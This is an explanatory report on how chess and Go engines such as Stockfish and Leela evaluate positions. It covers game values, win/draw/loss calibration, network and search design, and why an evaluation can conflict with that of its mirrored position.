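# How to tell whether a superhuman game engine evaluates positions correctly, and why its evaluations can conflict

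## Engines, evaluations and the missing answer key

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position, proposes a move and gives an evaluation, which is a number showing which side stands better and by how much. Players use these evaluations to prepare openings and to find out where a game went wrong. Go programs do the same for Go. The best engines in both games are now much stronger than any human, so nobody can look at one of their evaluations and mark it right or wrong.

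Sometimes, though, two evaluations conflict. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) give an example from a game by Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. They analyzed a position with Stockfish 15, the April 2022 version of a free engine that regularly wins the computer championships, at a search depth of 20 (nominally, twenty single moves of look-ahead). The evaluation was +0.66 pawns, a slight edge for White. Then they flipped the board top to bottom, swapped the colors of the pieces, and gave the move to the other side. This changes only which color each side plays, so the evaluation should have been -0.66. It was -2.17, a decisive advantage for Black.

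At least one of those numbers is wrong, and possibly both are, but no human can say which. The two evaluations conflicted at depth 20 but agreed within the study's tolerance at depths 19 and 21, and at every depth from 25 to 30. Martin and colleagues trace many such gaps to the order in which the engine examines moves. Depth 20 is still a realistic setting, since one of the strong players they interviewed described the analysis on chess.com as Stockfish at depth 18.

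### Every position has a right answer

An evaluation can be wrong only if the position has a correct one, and every position in chess and Go does. Neither game has dice or hidden cards, so both players always know everything that has happened, which game theorists call perfect information. Both games are also finite. In chess, fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move make a draw, and captures and pawn moves eventually run out. In Go, each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so the number of arrangements is huge but limited, and many rule sets forbid a move that recreates an earlier arrangement.

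In a game like this, every position has a game value, which is the result it leads to if both sides play perfectly. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) listed the three possibilities: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw.

To find the game value, start from finished games and work backwards. Take a toy game with six positions:

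| Position | Who moves | Can lead to | Game value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | White | B or C | 0 |
| B | Black | D or E | 0 |
| C | Black | F | -1 |
| D | nobody: White has won | | +1 |
| E | nobody: draw | | 0 |
| F | nobody: Black has won | | -1 |

The rules alone determine the values of D, E and F. In B, Black can choose between a White win and a draw, and takes the draw, so B is worth 0. In C, Black has only one move and it wins, so C is worth -1. In A, White chooses between 0 and -1 and takes the 0, so A is a draw. In general, the value v(P) of a position P is the largest value among the positions one move away when White is to move, and the smallest when Black is to move. This procedure is called backward induction. D, a win for White, has no effect on the value of A, because a perfect Black never allows it.

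The first proof by backward induction seems to be John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, from 1944. Textbooks often credit the method to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 article on chess, but Schwalbe and Walker found no backward induction in it (*Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, 1997). Zermelo asked how to define a "winning position" mathematically and how many moves a forced win can take. In 1928–29, László Kalmár clearly stated that every position is won, lost or drawn.

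For some games, the whole answer key is one simple rule. Shannon's example is Nim, where players take turns removing matches from piles and whoever takes the last match wins. To evaluate a position, you write the pile sizes in binary, one under the other. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play; otherwise, that player can win. For example, with piles of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11), each column contains two ones, so the player to move loses.

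Nobody knows a rule like that for chess, and Shannon doubted that one exists. The alternative is to check every possible game by brute force. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position and a game of 40 moves by each side, which gives 10^120 possible games. A machine that checked one game per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

This is too pessimistic, because many different games pass through the same positions, and backward induction has to settle each position only once. A better measure is the number of legal positions. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) describes how Tromp estimated it. He built a set of 8.7 × 10^45 arrangements that is certain to contain every legal position, drew two million of them at random, and worked out with other programmers' help which ones a real game could reach. A little over 5% qualified.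 Settling every legal position would still take about a billion times the age of the universe on a machine that settled a billion billion a second. Programmers have completed the calculation for positions with seven pieces or fewer, including kings, and stored the results in databases called tablebases. For nearly every other position, including the starting one, the game value exists but nobody knows it. Go has a larger board and is even further from being solved.

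### What engines compute instead

An evaluation is a substitute for the game value. Shannon sketched a simple one that gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth for each available move, and takes the difference between the two totals. The result can be almost any number, while the game value can only be a win, a draw or a loss. Shannon thought this was appropriate because, although an extra pawn that wins is as good as mate next move to a perfect player, a player who makes mistakes would much rather be a queen ahead. Modern engines have replaced Shannon's formula and use different scales. Stockfish's unit is still called a pawn, but 1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning against itself under set conditions. Leela Chess Zero, the other main chess engine in this report, can report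 a number between -1 (loss) and 1 (win).

A formula applied directly to the board can be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to take one back, the material count briefly shows White winning easily. Engines therefore search by trying out moves and replies, evaluating the positions at the end of each line, and carrying the numbers back to the start. Shannon gives a small example with three moves for White and three replies to each, which lead to nine positions. Black's best replies lead to +1, -7 and -6, so White picks the first move and the original position gets +1. This is backward induction with guesses in place of the results of finished games. One of the nine guesses becomes the evaluation of the original position, so any error in that guess carries over to the result. Stockfish uses a refined version of this search called alpha-beta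 search, which skips lines that cannot change the result. Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of promising moves and averages the evaluations it finds there.

A ply is one move by one player, and engines measure search depth in plies. A forced mate in five moves takes nine plies, because the fifth move is checkmate and gets no reply. The "depth 20" in the Carlsen example is nominally ten moves by each side, but Stockfish abandons most lines long before that depth and searches a few well beyond it.

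Each position an engine examines during a search is a node. Search effort is usually measured in nodes, but node counts are not a fair way to compare different engines. Stockfish searches millions of nodes per second, while Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, allowed Leela only 400 nodes per position by default and considered that enough for superhuman play.

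Leela can manage with so few because it puts far more computation into each one. Both engines evaluate positions with a value network, a neural network that takes in a position and returns an evaluation without looking ahead. Stockfish's network is small enough to run on an ordinary processor in less than a microsecond, while Leela's is much bigger and needs a graphics card. A neural network is roughly a very large formula whose coefficients come from training on examples. No answer key gives the correct evaluations for these examples, so for its latest release the Stockfish team trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. Because Stockfish's evaluations are partly learned from Leela's, agreement between the two engines is weaker evidence than it looks.

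All the main engines are open-source. Stockfish began in 2008 as an offshoot of Tord Romstad's program Glaurung. Marco Costalba, Romstad and Joona Kiiski made the early improvements, according to *Stockfish (Computer)*, its page on the Chessgames website. A volunteer community now develops it. Leela Chess Zero, also a community project, follows the design of AlphaZero, the program DeepMind used to show that a network could learn chess by playing against itself. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the leading open-source Go program. Like Leela, it combines a self-taught network with Monte Carlo tree search.

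### Too strong to mark

Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 18. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a 44-point lead predicts a score of about 56%. No one knows how much stronger either version is than the best humans because, according to the Stockfish documentation, a human would have to keep playing until they had at least a handful of draws and wins to measure the difference.

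Handicap games give a better idea of the gap between engines and human players. A version of Leela with specially trained networks plays these games with one of its pieces missing from the start. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that, without a rook, it won 39 fast games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. In Jerusalem that November, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players rated from 1900 to 2463, who had ninety minutes plus thirty seconds a move while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge the following March in which titled players could win $300 by beating a bot that gave up its queen for a knight, over a run of 30 blitz games. Of the several grandmasters who tried, only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

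To test a program, you run it and compare its output with the correct output. Software testers call the source of the correct output the test oracle. For a payroll program, the oracle might be an accountant with a calculator. Testers call the lack of an oracle the oracle problem, and Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) point out in *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* that chess engines are a clear case of it. If an engine plays better than any possible tester, it is unclear how the tester could justify calling one of its evaluations wrong.

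Strong players don't really try to find out whether an engine's evaluation is correct. Martin and colleagues asked two grandmasters, a FIDE Master and a Woman FIDE Master how they use engines, and all four said that depth 10 was not enough. One said they try to reach at least depth 30 "to be sure". They check the engine by running it for longer, which may well be good practice, but the deeper evaluation is also unchecked.

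An engine's wins are evidence that its evaluations are good on the whole, since an engine with useless evaluations would lose. They are much weaker evidence that any particular evaluation is correct. To choose a move, an engine only needs to rank the alternatives correctly. If we doubled every evaluation in a plain minimax search like Shannon's, the engine would play exactly the same moves and win the same games, although nearly all of its numbers would have changed. An engine can also win despite a bad evaluation because the line containing it is never played, or because the opponent isn't good enough to exploit the error.

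The handicap games show that results can differ widely from game values, because a result depends on who is playing and a game value doesn't. Hardly anyone doubts that the starting position without a rook is lost against perfect play, though nobody has proved it, yet Leela wins from it most of the time. The Leela Chess Zero project explains that the bots play as if their opponents were strong enough to score 50% at the odds. If the position is lost, every move has the same game value, so an engine that used only game values would have no basis for choosing between moves.

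Fluri and colleagues make the same distinction. People can easily judge whether an engine won, but not whether one of its individual decisions was correct. However, they can sometimes know how the right answers to two questions must be related, even when they know neither answer. Shannon showed, for example, that if chess allowed a player to pass, White could always get at least a draw from the starting position. If White has a winning move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black now faces the same position with the colours exchanged, so Black has no winning move either. The proof relies only on the fact that exchanging the colours exchanges the results, and doesn't require evaluating any position. The same fact shows that +0.66 and -2.17 can't both be correct evaluations of the Carlsen position and its mirror image.

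## What the number claims

We can't work out which evaluation of the Carlsen position is wrong, +0.66 or -2.17, unless the numbers have a definite meaning. For a long time, it was unclear what an evaluation meant. Abramson (1987), in *The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games*, found that earlier authors described it as a position's "worth", "merit", "strength", "quality" or "promise". None of those words tells us how to distinguish a correct evaluation from an incorrect one.

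An evaluation can reasonably mean three things. It can be an estimate of the game value. It can be an expected score, which is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw when particular players continue from the position. Or it can be only a way to rank moves, in which case the order of the numbers matters but their size doesn't. The same number can be correct in one of these senses and wrong in another.

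### Evaluation as game value

Suppose Leela gives a position +0.3. This can't be the game value, which on Leela's scale is always -1, 0 or 1. Shannon imagined a game between two players who know the true values and so have no use for a number like +0.3. They look at the pieces, and then either one of them resigns or they agree to a draw.

As a statement about the game value, then, +0.3 can at best express a degree of confidence. It could mean 30% confidence that White can force a win and 70% confidence in a draw. It could also mean 65% confidence that White can force a win and 35% confidence that Black can, since 0.65 - 0.35 is also 0.3.

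*Statistical Feature Combination*, a paper on programs that evaluate positions from a list of measurable features, defines a position's evaluation as the probability, given its features, that it is a win if both sides play optimally. Suppose that 65% of the positions with the same features are wins and the rest are losses. Then 65% is the correct evaluation for every one of them, even though each is either a win or a loss. A program with a different list of features would group the positions differently, and might correctly give one of them 40%.

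A single position can show that an engine's confidence was wrong only if the engine was completely certain. To test a confidence of 65%, you need many positions that the engine evaluated at 65% and whose game values you know. In chess, the positions with known game values are mostly endings with very few pieces.

A Stockfish evaluation of 3.00 is only a prediction, but some evaluations state the game value with certainty. Since version 16, Stockfish has reported 200.00 when it enters a position that a tablebase lists as won, and slightly less when it has found a forced way to reach one. For example, 199.50 means that the tablebase win is 50 plies away. If the position is really a draw, such an evaluation is false.

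### Evaluation as expected score

An expected score is about games that somebody could actually play, so once you fix the players and the time limit, you can estimate it by having them play many games from the position and averaging the results. Engines need some source of variation, or they may repeat the same game. The expected score can be any number from 0 to 1, so 0.65 can be exactly right for a single position.

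Abramson proposed evaluating a position by the average result when both sides choose their moves at random. People don't play chess this way, but the average is a definite quantity, and you can estimate it by playing random games to the end. You can also use it to compare two evaluation functions, because the better one comes closer to the true average.

Different players have different expected scores in the same position, so converting an evaluation into an expected score requires choosing whose score to use. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who uses engine evaluations to measure how well people play, raises this problem in his University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025). According to his *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), a one-pawn advantage goes with a score of roughly 70% between players rated about 2000, and with a higher score between stronger players.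 *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) shows that when one player is much stronger than the other, the whole curve of average score against evaluation shifts sideways, so an evaluation of 0.00 no longer goes with an even score.

The chess site Lichess has its own formula for converting centipawns into a winning percentage for human games. At 100 centipawns, it gives 59%. Stockfish's convention gives 50% wins and almost 50% draws, an expected score of about 75%. In a forum thread titled *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a user noticed that Stockfish's curve is much steeper and asked which of the two was still valid. Both can be right because they describe different players.

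### Stockfish's win/draw/loss model

Stockfish evaluates positions in whole numbers on an internal scale. It used to divide them by 208, the value of a pawn in its old hand-written evaluation, and show the result in pawns. After the switch to a neural network, 208 no longer had anything to do with the evaluation, and the meaning of the displayed number began to change. The programmer Joost VandeVondele listed the changes in a note reproduced in *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) on Next Chess Move, a site that tests each development version of Stockfish. In June 2020, a displayed advantage of 1.13 meant that Stockfish had a 50% chance of beating itself. By July 2022, the same chance required a displayed advantage of 1.67.

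VandeVondele's change set 1.00 at that 50% point. The definition is based on games from Fishtest, the network of volunteers' computers where the project tests its changes. Each side has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move in these games. Ordinary users got the new unit in December 2022 with Stockfish 15.1.

The Carlsen example used Stockfish 15, which predates this change. In that version, a displayed evaluation of 1.34 corresponded to a 50% chance of winning. Dividing by 1.34 roughly converts evaluations to the new unit. The two evaluations still conflict after conversion, since +0.66 becomes about +0.49 and -2.17 becomes about -1.62.

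Stockfish turns its internal value v into three probabilities with a win/draw/loss model:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp((a - v) / b))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + exp((a + v) / b))

P(draw) = 1 - P(win) - P(loss)

The formula for a loss is the formula for a win with -v in place of v, because one side's loss is the other side's win. When v equals a, the exponent is zero and P(win) is one half, so a is the internal value at which Stockfish wins half its games. The parameter b controls how sharply the probability rises around that point. Stockfish displays 100 × v/a centipawns, so a displayed value of 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of winning.

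Both parameters depend on how much material is left. *Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer*, a web page for trying out the model, explains that material is the total value of both sides' pieces, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. A full board totals 78. The model's reference point is 58, the total after, for example, the players have exchanged queens and one pawn each.

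The programmer Robert Nurnberg made the latest fit on 1 September 2026, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) gives the formulas. With x standing for the material count divided by 58, they are:

a = -142.721x³ + 372.352x² - 340.711x + 415.235

b = 5.938x³ + 15.613x² - 30.578x + 69.639

At material 58, x is 1, so a is about 304.2 and b about 60.6. For an even position, v = 0 and a/b is 5.02. Since exp(5.02) is about 151, the probability of a win is 1/152, or 0.66%. The probability of a loss is the same, which leaves 98.7% for a draw. For v = 152, half of a, the exponent is 2.51 and the probability of a win is 1/13.3, or 7.5%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

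| Displayed evaluation | v | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.30 | 91 | 2.9% | 97.0% | 0.1% | 51.4% |
| 0.50 | 152 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% | 53.7% |
| 1.00 | 304 | 50% | 50% | 0.0% | 75% |
| 1.50 | 456 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 96.2% |
| 2.00 | 608 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 99.7% |

As a Stockfish evaluation rises from zero, nearly all of the change in expected score happens between +0.50 and +1.50. The predicted result of Stockfish playing itself is a draw below that range and a win above it. An evaluation of +0.30 means an expected score of 51.4%, barely different from the 50% at zero. On Leela's scale, which runs from -1 to 1, +0.3 means an expected score of 65%.

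Material makes a moderate difference. With a full board, the formulas give a = 283 and b = 71, so an even position ends in a draw 96.3% of the time. At material 17, the lowest count in the fit, they give a = 344 and b = 62, and the draw rate rises to 99.2%.

The fit used 109 million positions from 2,046,412 games. Development versions of Stockfish from 19 to 29 August 2026 played these games against opponents of almost exactly equal strength. Every game began from an opening in a collection called UHO_Lichess. "UHO" stands for "unbalanced human openings", which give one side a clear advantage from the start. Stockfish's testers use openings like these because top engines draw almost every game that begins from a balanced position, and the testers learn little from draws about which version is better. About half of the positions came from drawn games.

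So the 98.7% draw rate comes from fast games between two copies of roughly the same engine, starting from lopsided positions. It is also a frequency for a large group of positions. Stockfish won about half of its games from positions with material 58 and v near 304. If it won 90% of its games from one of those positions and 10% from another, an evaluation of 1.00 would still be correct for the group but a poor forecast for either position.

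### The same engine with different numbers

Nurnberg's fit also changed the scale by lowering the constant a at material 58 from 385 to 304. The engine used to display v = 300 as 78 centipawns (300/385) and now displays it as 99, which Nurnberg rounds to 100. An old evaluation of 1.00 became about 1.27. The update changed only the displayed centipawns and probabilities, so the engine's moves stayed the same.

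By Stockfish's own convention, the versions from late August displayed the wrong numbers. They showed about 0.78 in positions from which they won half their games, when they should have shown 1.00. The programmers could find this error by comparing evaluations with results, without a chess player's help. It would not have been an error if the displayed number only had to put moves in the right order.

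Earlier corrections were smaller. In January 2024 the constant rose from 328 to 345 because a change to the networks had raised the internal values, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145* (2024). It reached 385 two years later. The note on the 2026 drop gives no cause. The network's internal values may have become smaller, or Stockfish may have become better at winning from a given advantage, and one can't tell which from the constant alone.

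Stockfish 19 came out four days after the September fit, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) records. The convention is meant to make evaluations comparable between versions, but it does so only partly, because "against itself" refers to a new and stronger player each time. If Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19 both show 1.00, they predict the results of different matches.

### Leela's probabilities and the opponent

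Leela's networks have given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss since July 2019, as Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* explains. Earlier networks gave only an expected score. Players care whether a position is a certain draw or one that each side wins half the time, but the expected score is 0.5 in both cases.

The project illustrates the difference with two drawn games from season 17 of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Game 71 was a dead draw from early on, and Leela's probabilities reflected this. In game 53, Stockfish's evaluation was 0.00 from move 22 on, while Leela put the probability of a draw below one half until about move 50. The draw doesn't show that Stockfish was right, because a result with a probability of, say, 40% is not surprising.

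The project's page also shows a sample of Leela's output, 33 centipawns with 39.5% wins, 32.4% draws and 28.1% losses. In Stockfish's 2026 model, 33 centipawns at material 58 means about 3% wins. The two engines use the same name for the unit, but their conversions differ and are based on different kinds of games. The project deliberately introduces some blunders into the games that train Leela's network. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* reports that recent networks give the starting position a draw probability of around 58%. Matches between top engines from that position are almost all draws, so Leela's default percentages are not a good forecast for such a match.

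Version 0.30 of Leela, from July 2023, has two settings that describe the players' strength. The first, WDLCalibrationElo, takes a player's rating. A lower rating means less accurate play, so Leela gives draws a lower probability. The second, Contempt, takes the rating difference between the two players. In computer chess, contempt is an engine's willingness to avoid a draw because it assumes the opponent is weaker. The ratings are for fast games, and the project suggests adding 50 points each time the thinking time doubles. *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* shows a typical use, in which the grandmaster Matthew Sadler sets Leela up for a game where he has White against someone rated 400 points lower, to find openings that maximize his winning chances.

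With these settings, one position can have many evaluations, and each can be correct for its own pair of players. Contempt also changes which moves Leela chooses. Suppose that one move always leads to a draw, and another loses against perfect play but would win 70% of the time against this opponent and lose the other 30%. The first move has the better game value, but the second has the higher expected score, 0.7 against 0.5. Another setting, WDLEvalObjectivity, determines whether Leela reports the evaluation for the chosen players or a more objective one for the moves it has selected.

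The 2023 settings did not always match the players the user wanted to simulate. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* explains that the conversion from ratings to accuracy relied on games between engines, where rating differences behave differently from ordinary rating differences below about 2800. To simulate a 2700 player against a 2300 player in version 0.30, you had to enter 2750 and 2550. Sadler had entered 2700 and 2300 at half the full contempt effect, and got roughly what the corrected model gives for 2300 against 1950 at full effect. Version 0.31 added a new rating model that works down to 1500, and it fixed a bug that had weakened contempt for some networks.

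Even with the right ratings, Leela only partly imitates the players. The settings adjust the probabilities but don't weaken the search, which still finds tactics that a 2000-rated player would miss. When White's advantage depends on such a tactic, Leela is likely to overestimate White's results in games between 2000-rated players.

The 2023 version also introduced a score called WDL_mu, on which +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, as it does for Stockfish. This gives the two engines' evaluations the same unit, and the project says it makes them directly comparable. However, the evaluations still refer to different players unless the user chooses settings that match Stockfish playing itself on Fishtest.

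### Evaluation as an order of moves

An engine can play well even if most of its evaluations are wrong, as long as it gives its highest evaluation to a move that keeps the best available result. Abramson gives an example in which the program that judges game value less accurately chooses the better move. There are ten possible moves, of which eight win and two lose, and both programs count any evaluation above 0.5 as a win. Program A is right about nine moves, but it gives its highest evaluation, 0.95, to a losing move, so it plays that move and loses. Program B is right about only six, because it mistakes four winning moves for losing ones, but it plays correctly because its highest evaluation, 0.90, goes to a winning move.

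Playing strength can't show that the scale is right, because a plain minimax player chooses the same moves after any change that keeps its evaluations in the same order, such as doubling them all. Suppose every evaluation e becomes g(e), where g is any increasing function. The largest and smallest evaluations in any group are still the largest and smallest, so a position that had the value m now has the value g(m), at every step back to the start of the search. White's best move is therefore the same as before. In Shannon's example, White's three moves are worth +1, -7 and -6. Cubing all the evaluations turns these into +1, -343 and -216, and White still picks the first.

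The function g can distort the scale by any amount. An engine that showed a 98% chance of winning for a slight edge and 99% for an extra queen could play the same moves as an engine with accurate probabilities, and so win just as often.

Unlike a plain minimax program, Stockfish decides which lines to skip partly by comparing internal values with fixed thresholds. Rescaling those values would therefore change its play unless the programmers adjusted the thresholds too. Stockfish converts its values to centipawns after the search, so the conversion doesn't affect its moves.

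The argument fails for a search that takes averages. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2016) give a small example for games with dice, such as backgammon. One move leads to 0 or 40 with equal chances, and another leads to 20 or 30. The averages are 20 and 25, so the second move is better. If you square all four numbers, which keeps them in the same order, the averages become 800 and 650, so the first move is better. Slides from the University of Waterloo give the general rule that when a program averages, the only safe changes are to multiply every evaluation by the same positive number and to add a constant.

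Leela's search averages expected scores, so the relative spacing of those scores affects its moves. Leela's wins are some evidence that the spacing is reasonable, but they can't show that the probabilities are right, because some large errors wouldn't change its moves. Suppose the expected scores were right and we moved each one halfway towards 0.5, so that 0.9 became 0.7 and 0.2 became 0.35. Every average would also move halfway towards 0.5, and their order would stay the same. If we also halved the bonus that the search gives to moves it has hardly explored, Leela would play exactly as before, but its expected scores would be much too close to 0.5.

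Some programmers do build their evaluations to predict results. Ban's *Automatic Learning of Evaluation, with Applications to Computer Chess* describes a program that learns by adjusting its evaluation until it better predicts the results of a large collection of games. A top-rated program used the method for ten years and won several world championships. Regan objects that evaluations still don't have to match results, since a programmer can change the reported numbers without affecting play as long as their order stays the same. The two positions are compatible, because learning to predict results is a good way to get a good order, but an engine with a good order can still report numbers that predict results badly. Regan's example is Houdini, a commercial engine that advertised calibrated evaluations. His *Sliding-Scale Problems* reports that Houdini's figures didn't match his data from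 slower games for players of any rating.

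## How the network and the search produce an evaluation

After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6, each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares and brought out a knight, and White is to move. Stockfish and Leela both evaluate this position with a network and a search, but their networks and searches differ. Each engine also has several places where equivalent positions can get different numbers.

### Stockfish's network

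The input to Stockfish's network is a list of ones and zeros. Each entry represents a combination of a king's square, a kind of piece and that piece's square, such as "White king on e1, White knight on f3". The version that the Chessprogramming wiki describes has 45,056 entries (64 king squares × 64 piece squares × 11 kinds of piece). The two kings count as one kind because every entry already includes one king's position. In our example, 32 entries are 1, one for each piece on the board, and the rest are 0.

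The network takes in two such lists, one built around each player's king. Black's list uses the board flipped top to bottom, and the list of the player to move comes first. As a result, a position and its color-swapped mirror image produce exactly the same two lists. The network alone therefore can't have caused the conflict between the two evaluations of the Carlsen position, so the difference must have arisen in the search.

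Other symmetries depend on the choice of inputs. The input set in Stockfish's 2025 source code also flips the board left to right when necessary to keep the king on the same half, so a position and its left-right reflection get the same evaluation. In an ending without pawns or castling rights, rotating the board by 90 degrees makes no difference under the rules, but it gives the network a different list of inputs, so the two evaluations may differ.

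In the 2025 version, each entry that equals 1 contributes a fixed column of 3,072 numbers, and the first layer adds these columns together. Three much smaller layers then turn the sums into an evaluation. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) reports that in an earlier version, the first layer had 10.5 million parameters and the other three had 17,500 in total.

This lopsided design makes the network fast. If White plays Bb5, the entry for a bishop on f1 becomes 0 and the entry for a bishop on b5 becomes 1, so the program subtracts one column and adds another in each list, and leaves the other 31 columns alone. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) credits this shortcut with letting engines evaluate millions of positions during a search. The shortcut also gave the design its name, NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". A king move takes more computation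 because it changes every entry in that player's list.

Stockfish 18 added inputs that record which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 removed the redundant ones, added inputs for pairs of pawns, and dropped a smaller second network that had evaluated some positions since version 16.1.

The search doesn't use the network's output directly. In the Stockfish evaluation code from 2025, the program first adds a term called optimism, which depends on how well the search is going for the player to move. The same later position can therefore get different evaluations in searches that started from different positions. The program then shrinks the result as a draw under the fifty-move rule comes closer:

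v → v × (1 - n/212)

Here n is the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move. In our example n is 2 and the reduction is under 1%. When n is 80, with only 20 plies left before the draw, the evaluation keeps 62% of its size. A participant in the forum thread *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?* (2025) noticed that engines show a large advantage so close to a draw, and this limited reduction helps explain why.

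### Stockfish's search

Shannon's example shows which moves alpha-beta search can skip. One of White's possible moves is worth +1. If the first Black reply the program examines to another move leads to -7, that move is worth at most -7, so the program can skip Black's other replies to it. To apply this everywhere in the tree, the program tracks two bounds. Alpha is the score the player to move can already get elsewhere, and beta is the most the opponent will allow. Once a move scores beta or more, the program stops examining that position.

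Plain alpha-beta search to a fixed depth always returns the same number as a search of every move to that depth. The order in which it searches the moves affects only how long it takes. If the network evaluated mirrored positions alike, the search would too.

But plain alpha-beta search is too slow. Stockfish uses iterative deepening, which means it searches to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on until it runs out of time. By the estimate in Stockfish's documentation, an engine that examined every move would reach depth 8, or maybe 10. To go deeper, Stockfish takes shortcuts that are usually right, and its 2025 search code shows how they work.

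Pruning leaves some moves out of the search altogether. With four plies left to search, if the position isn't improving for the player to move, Stockfish stops considering quiet moves (roughly, those that capture nothing) after about nine moves. It also tests what happens if the player passes. If a shallower search shows that the position still reaches beta after the pass, Stockfish skips the position. The pass test fails when having to move is a disadvantage, which is common in king-and-pawn endings, so Stockfish doesn't use it when the player has only a king and pawns.

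Reductions are safer than pruning. Stockfish searches the moves it expects to be best to full depth and later moves less deeply. If a later move does better than expected, Stockfish searches it again at greater depth. It also uses extensions, which can add up to three plies to the search of a move that seems much better than all the alternatives.

Together, these shortcuts remove nearly all of the search tree. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 examined an average of about 1.5 moves per ply, which gives 1.5^50, or about 640 million nodes. Examining 30 moves at every ply would require about 10^74. Because of these shortcuts, Stockfish sometimes misses a short forced mate that a plain search would have found at a lower depth.

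At the end of each line, Stockfish continues with captures and a few other forcing moves until the position is quiet enough to evaluate. Programmers call this quiescence search. Stockfish then passes the evaluation of one of these quiet positions back up the tree, much as in Shannon's example.

The shortcuts depend on which moves the engine searches first, so move order can change the result, as a later section explains. The result also depends on when the search stops. An engine may have found a key reply in one position but not yet in its mirror image. Searching one ply deeper can remove the difference between the two evaluations, as it did for the Carlsen position at depth 21.

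### Corrections learned during the search

Stockfish also adjusts its evaluations as it searches. Suppose the network repeatedly gives about +0.5 to positions with a certain pawn structure, but searching them gives about +0.3. Stockfish records the difference in its correction history and lowers its evaluation of other positions with that pawn structure. In the first version, deeper searches counted for more, and the largest possible correction was 32 internal units, roughly a tenth of a pawn, according to the programmers' note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history*.

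By 2025, Stockfish kept similar records for the placement of knights and bishops, for each side's pieces other than pawns, and for recent moves. Stockfish 18's developers say that search improvements including these corrections help it detect stalemates and evaluate fortresses, where one side holds a draw despite being far behind in material.

The corrections make an evaluation depend on what the engine has searched before. Stockfish normally clears them only at the start of a new game. If you analyze a position and then its mirror image without clearing them, the second search starts with corrections from the first, so a fair test has to reset the engine in between.

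### Leela's network

Leela's network takes in the board square by square. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe its design, which is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Each of the 64 squares takes the place of a word, with 112 numbers as input:

| Numbers | What they record |
|---|---|
| 96 | which of the 12 kinds of piece stood on the square, in the current position and the seven before it |
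| 8 | whether each of those eight positions was a repetition |
| 4 | castling rights |
| 1 | whether Black is to move |
| 1 | plies since the last capture or pawn move, divided by 100 |
| 2 | constants left over from older networks |

Our example has only four earlier positions, so copies of the starting position fill the three empty places. The moves 1. Nf3 Nc6 2. e4 e5 lead to the same board with a different history. If you set up the board without any moves, the input contains eight copies of the current position. Leela's network can therefore give three different evaluations of one board before the search begins.

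The program turns the board so that the player to move is always at the bottom. The inputs for a position and its color-swapped mirror image then differ only in the number that says whether Black is to move. Monroe and colleagues found in early experiments that the last 16 input numbers had no visible effect on performance. That suggests the two evaluations usually differ little, though they could still differ a lot in a particular position. Reflecting the board left to right, or rotating it, changes the input much more. Leela can learn from its training games that such boards are equivalent, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will. Fluri and colleagues measured how often its evaluations disagree, and a separate section covers their results.

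The released network that *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes has 15 layers and keeps 1,024 numbers for each square. Each layer updates every square's numbers using those of the other squares. The network's two main outputs are the policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and the value, which gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

The network itself looks ahead to some extent. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied an older Leela network on difficult puzzles that it solved. From the network's internal numbers, they could predict the player's next move after the current one with 92% accuracy. So the network may work out part of what follows even when Leela evaluates a position "without search", meaning that the program generates no later positions.

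### Leela's search

Leela's search grows a tree one visit at a time. Each visit starts at the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't evaluated yet. The network estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss from this position. The search subtracts the probability of a loss from that of a win and includes the result in the averages for all the positions on the way. In the sample from Leela Chess Zero, with 39.5% wins and 28.1% losses, the result is 0.114.

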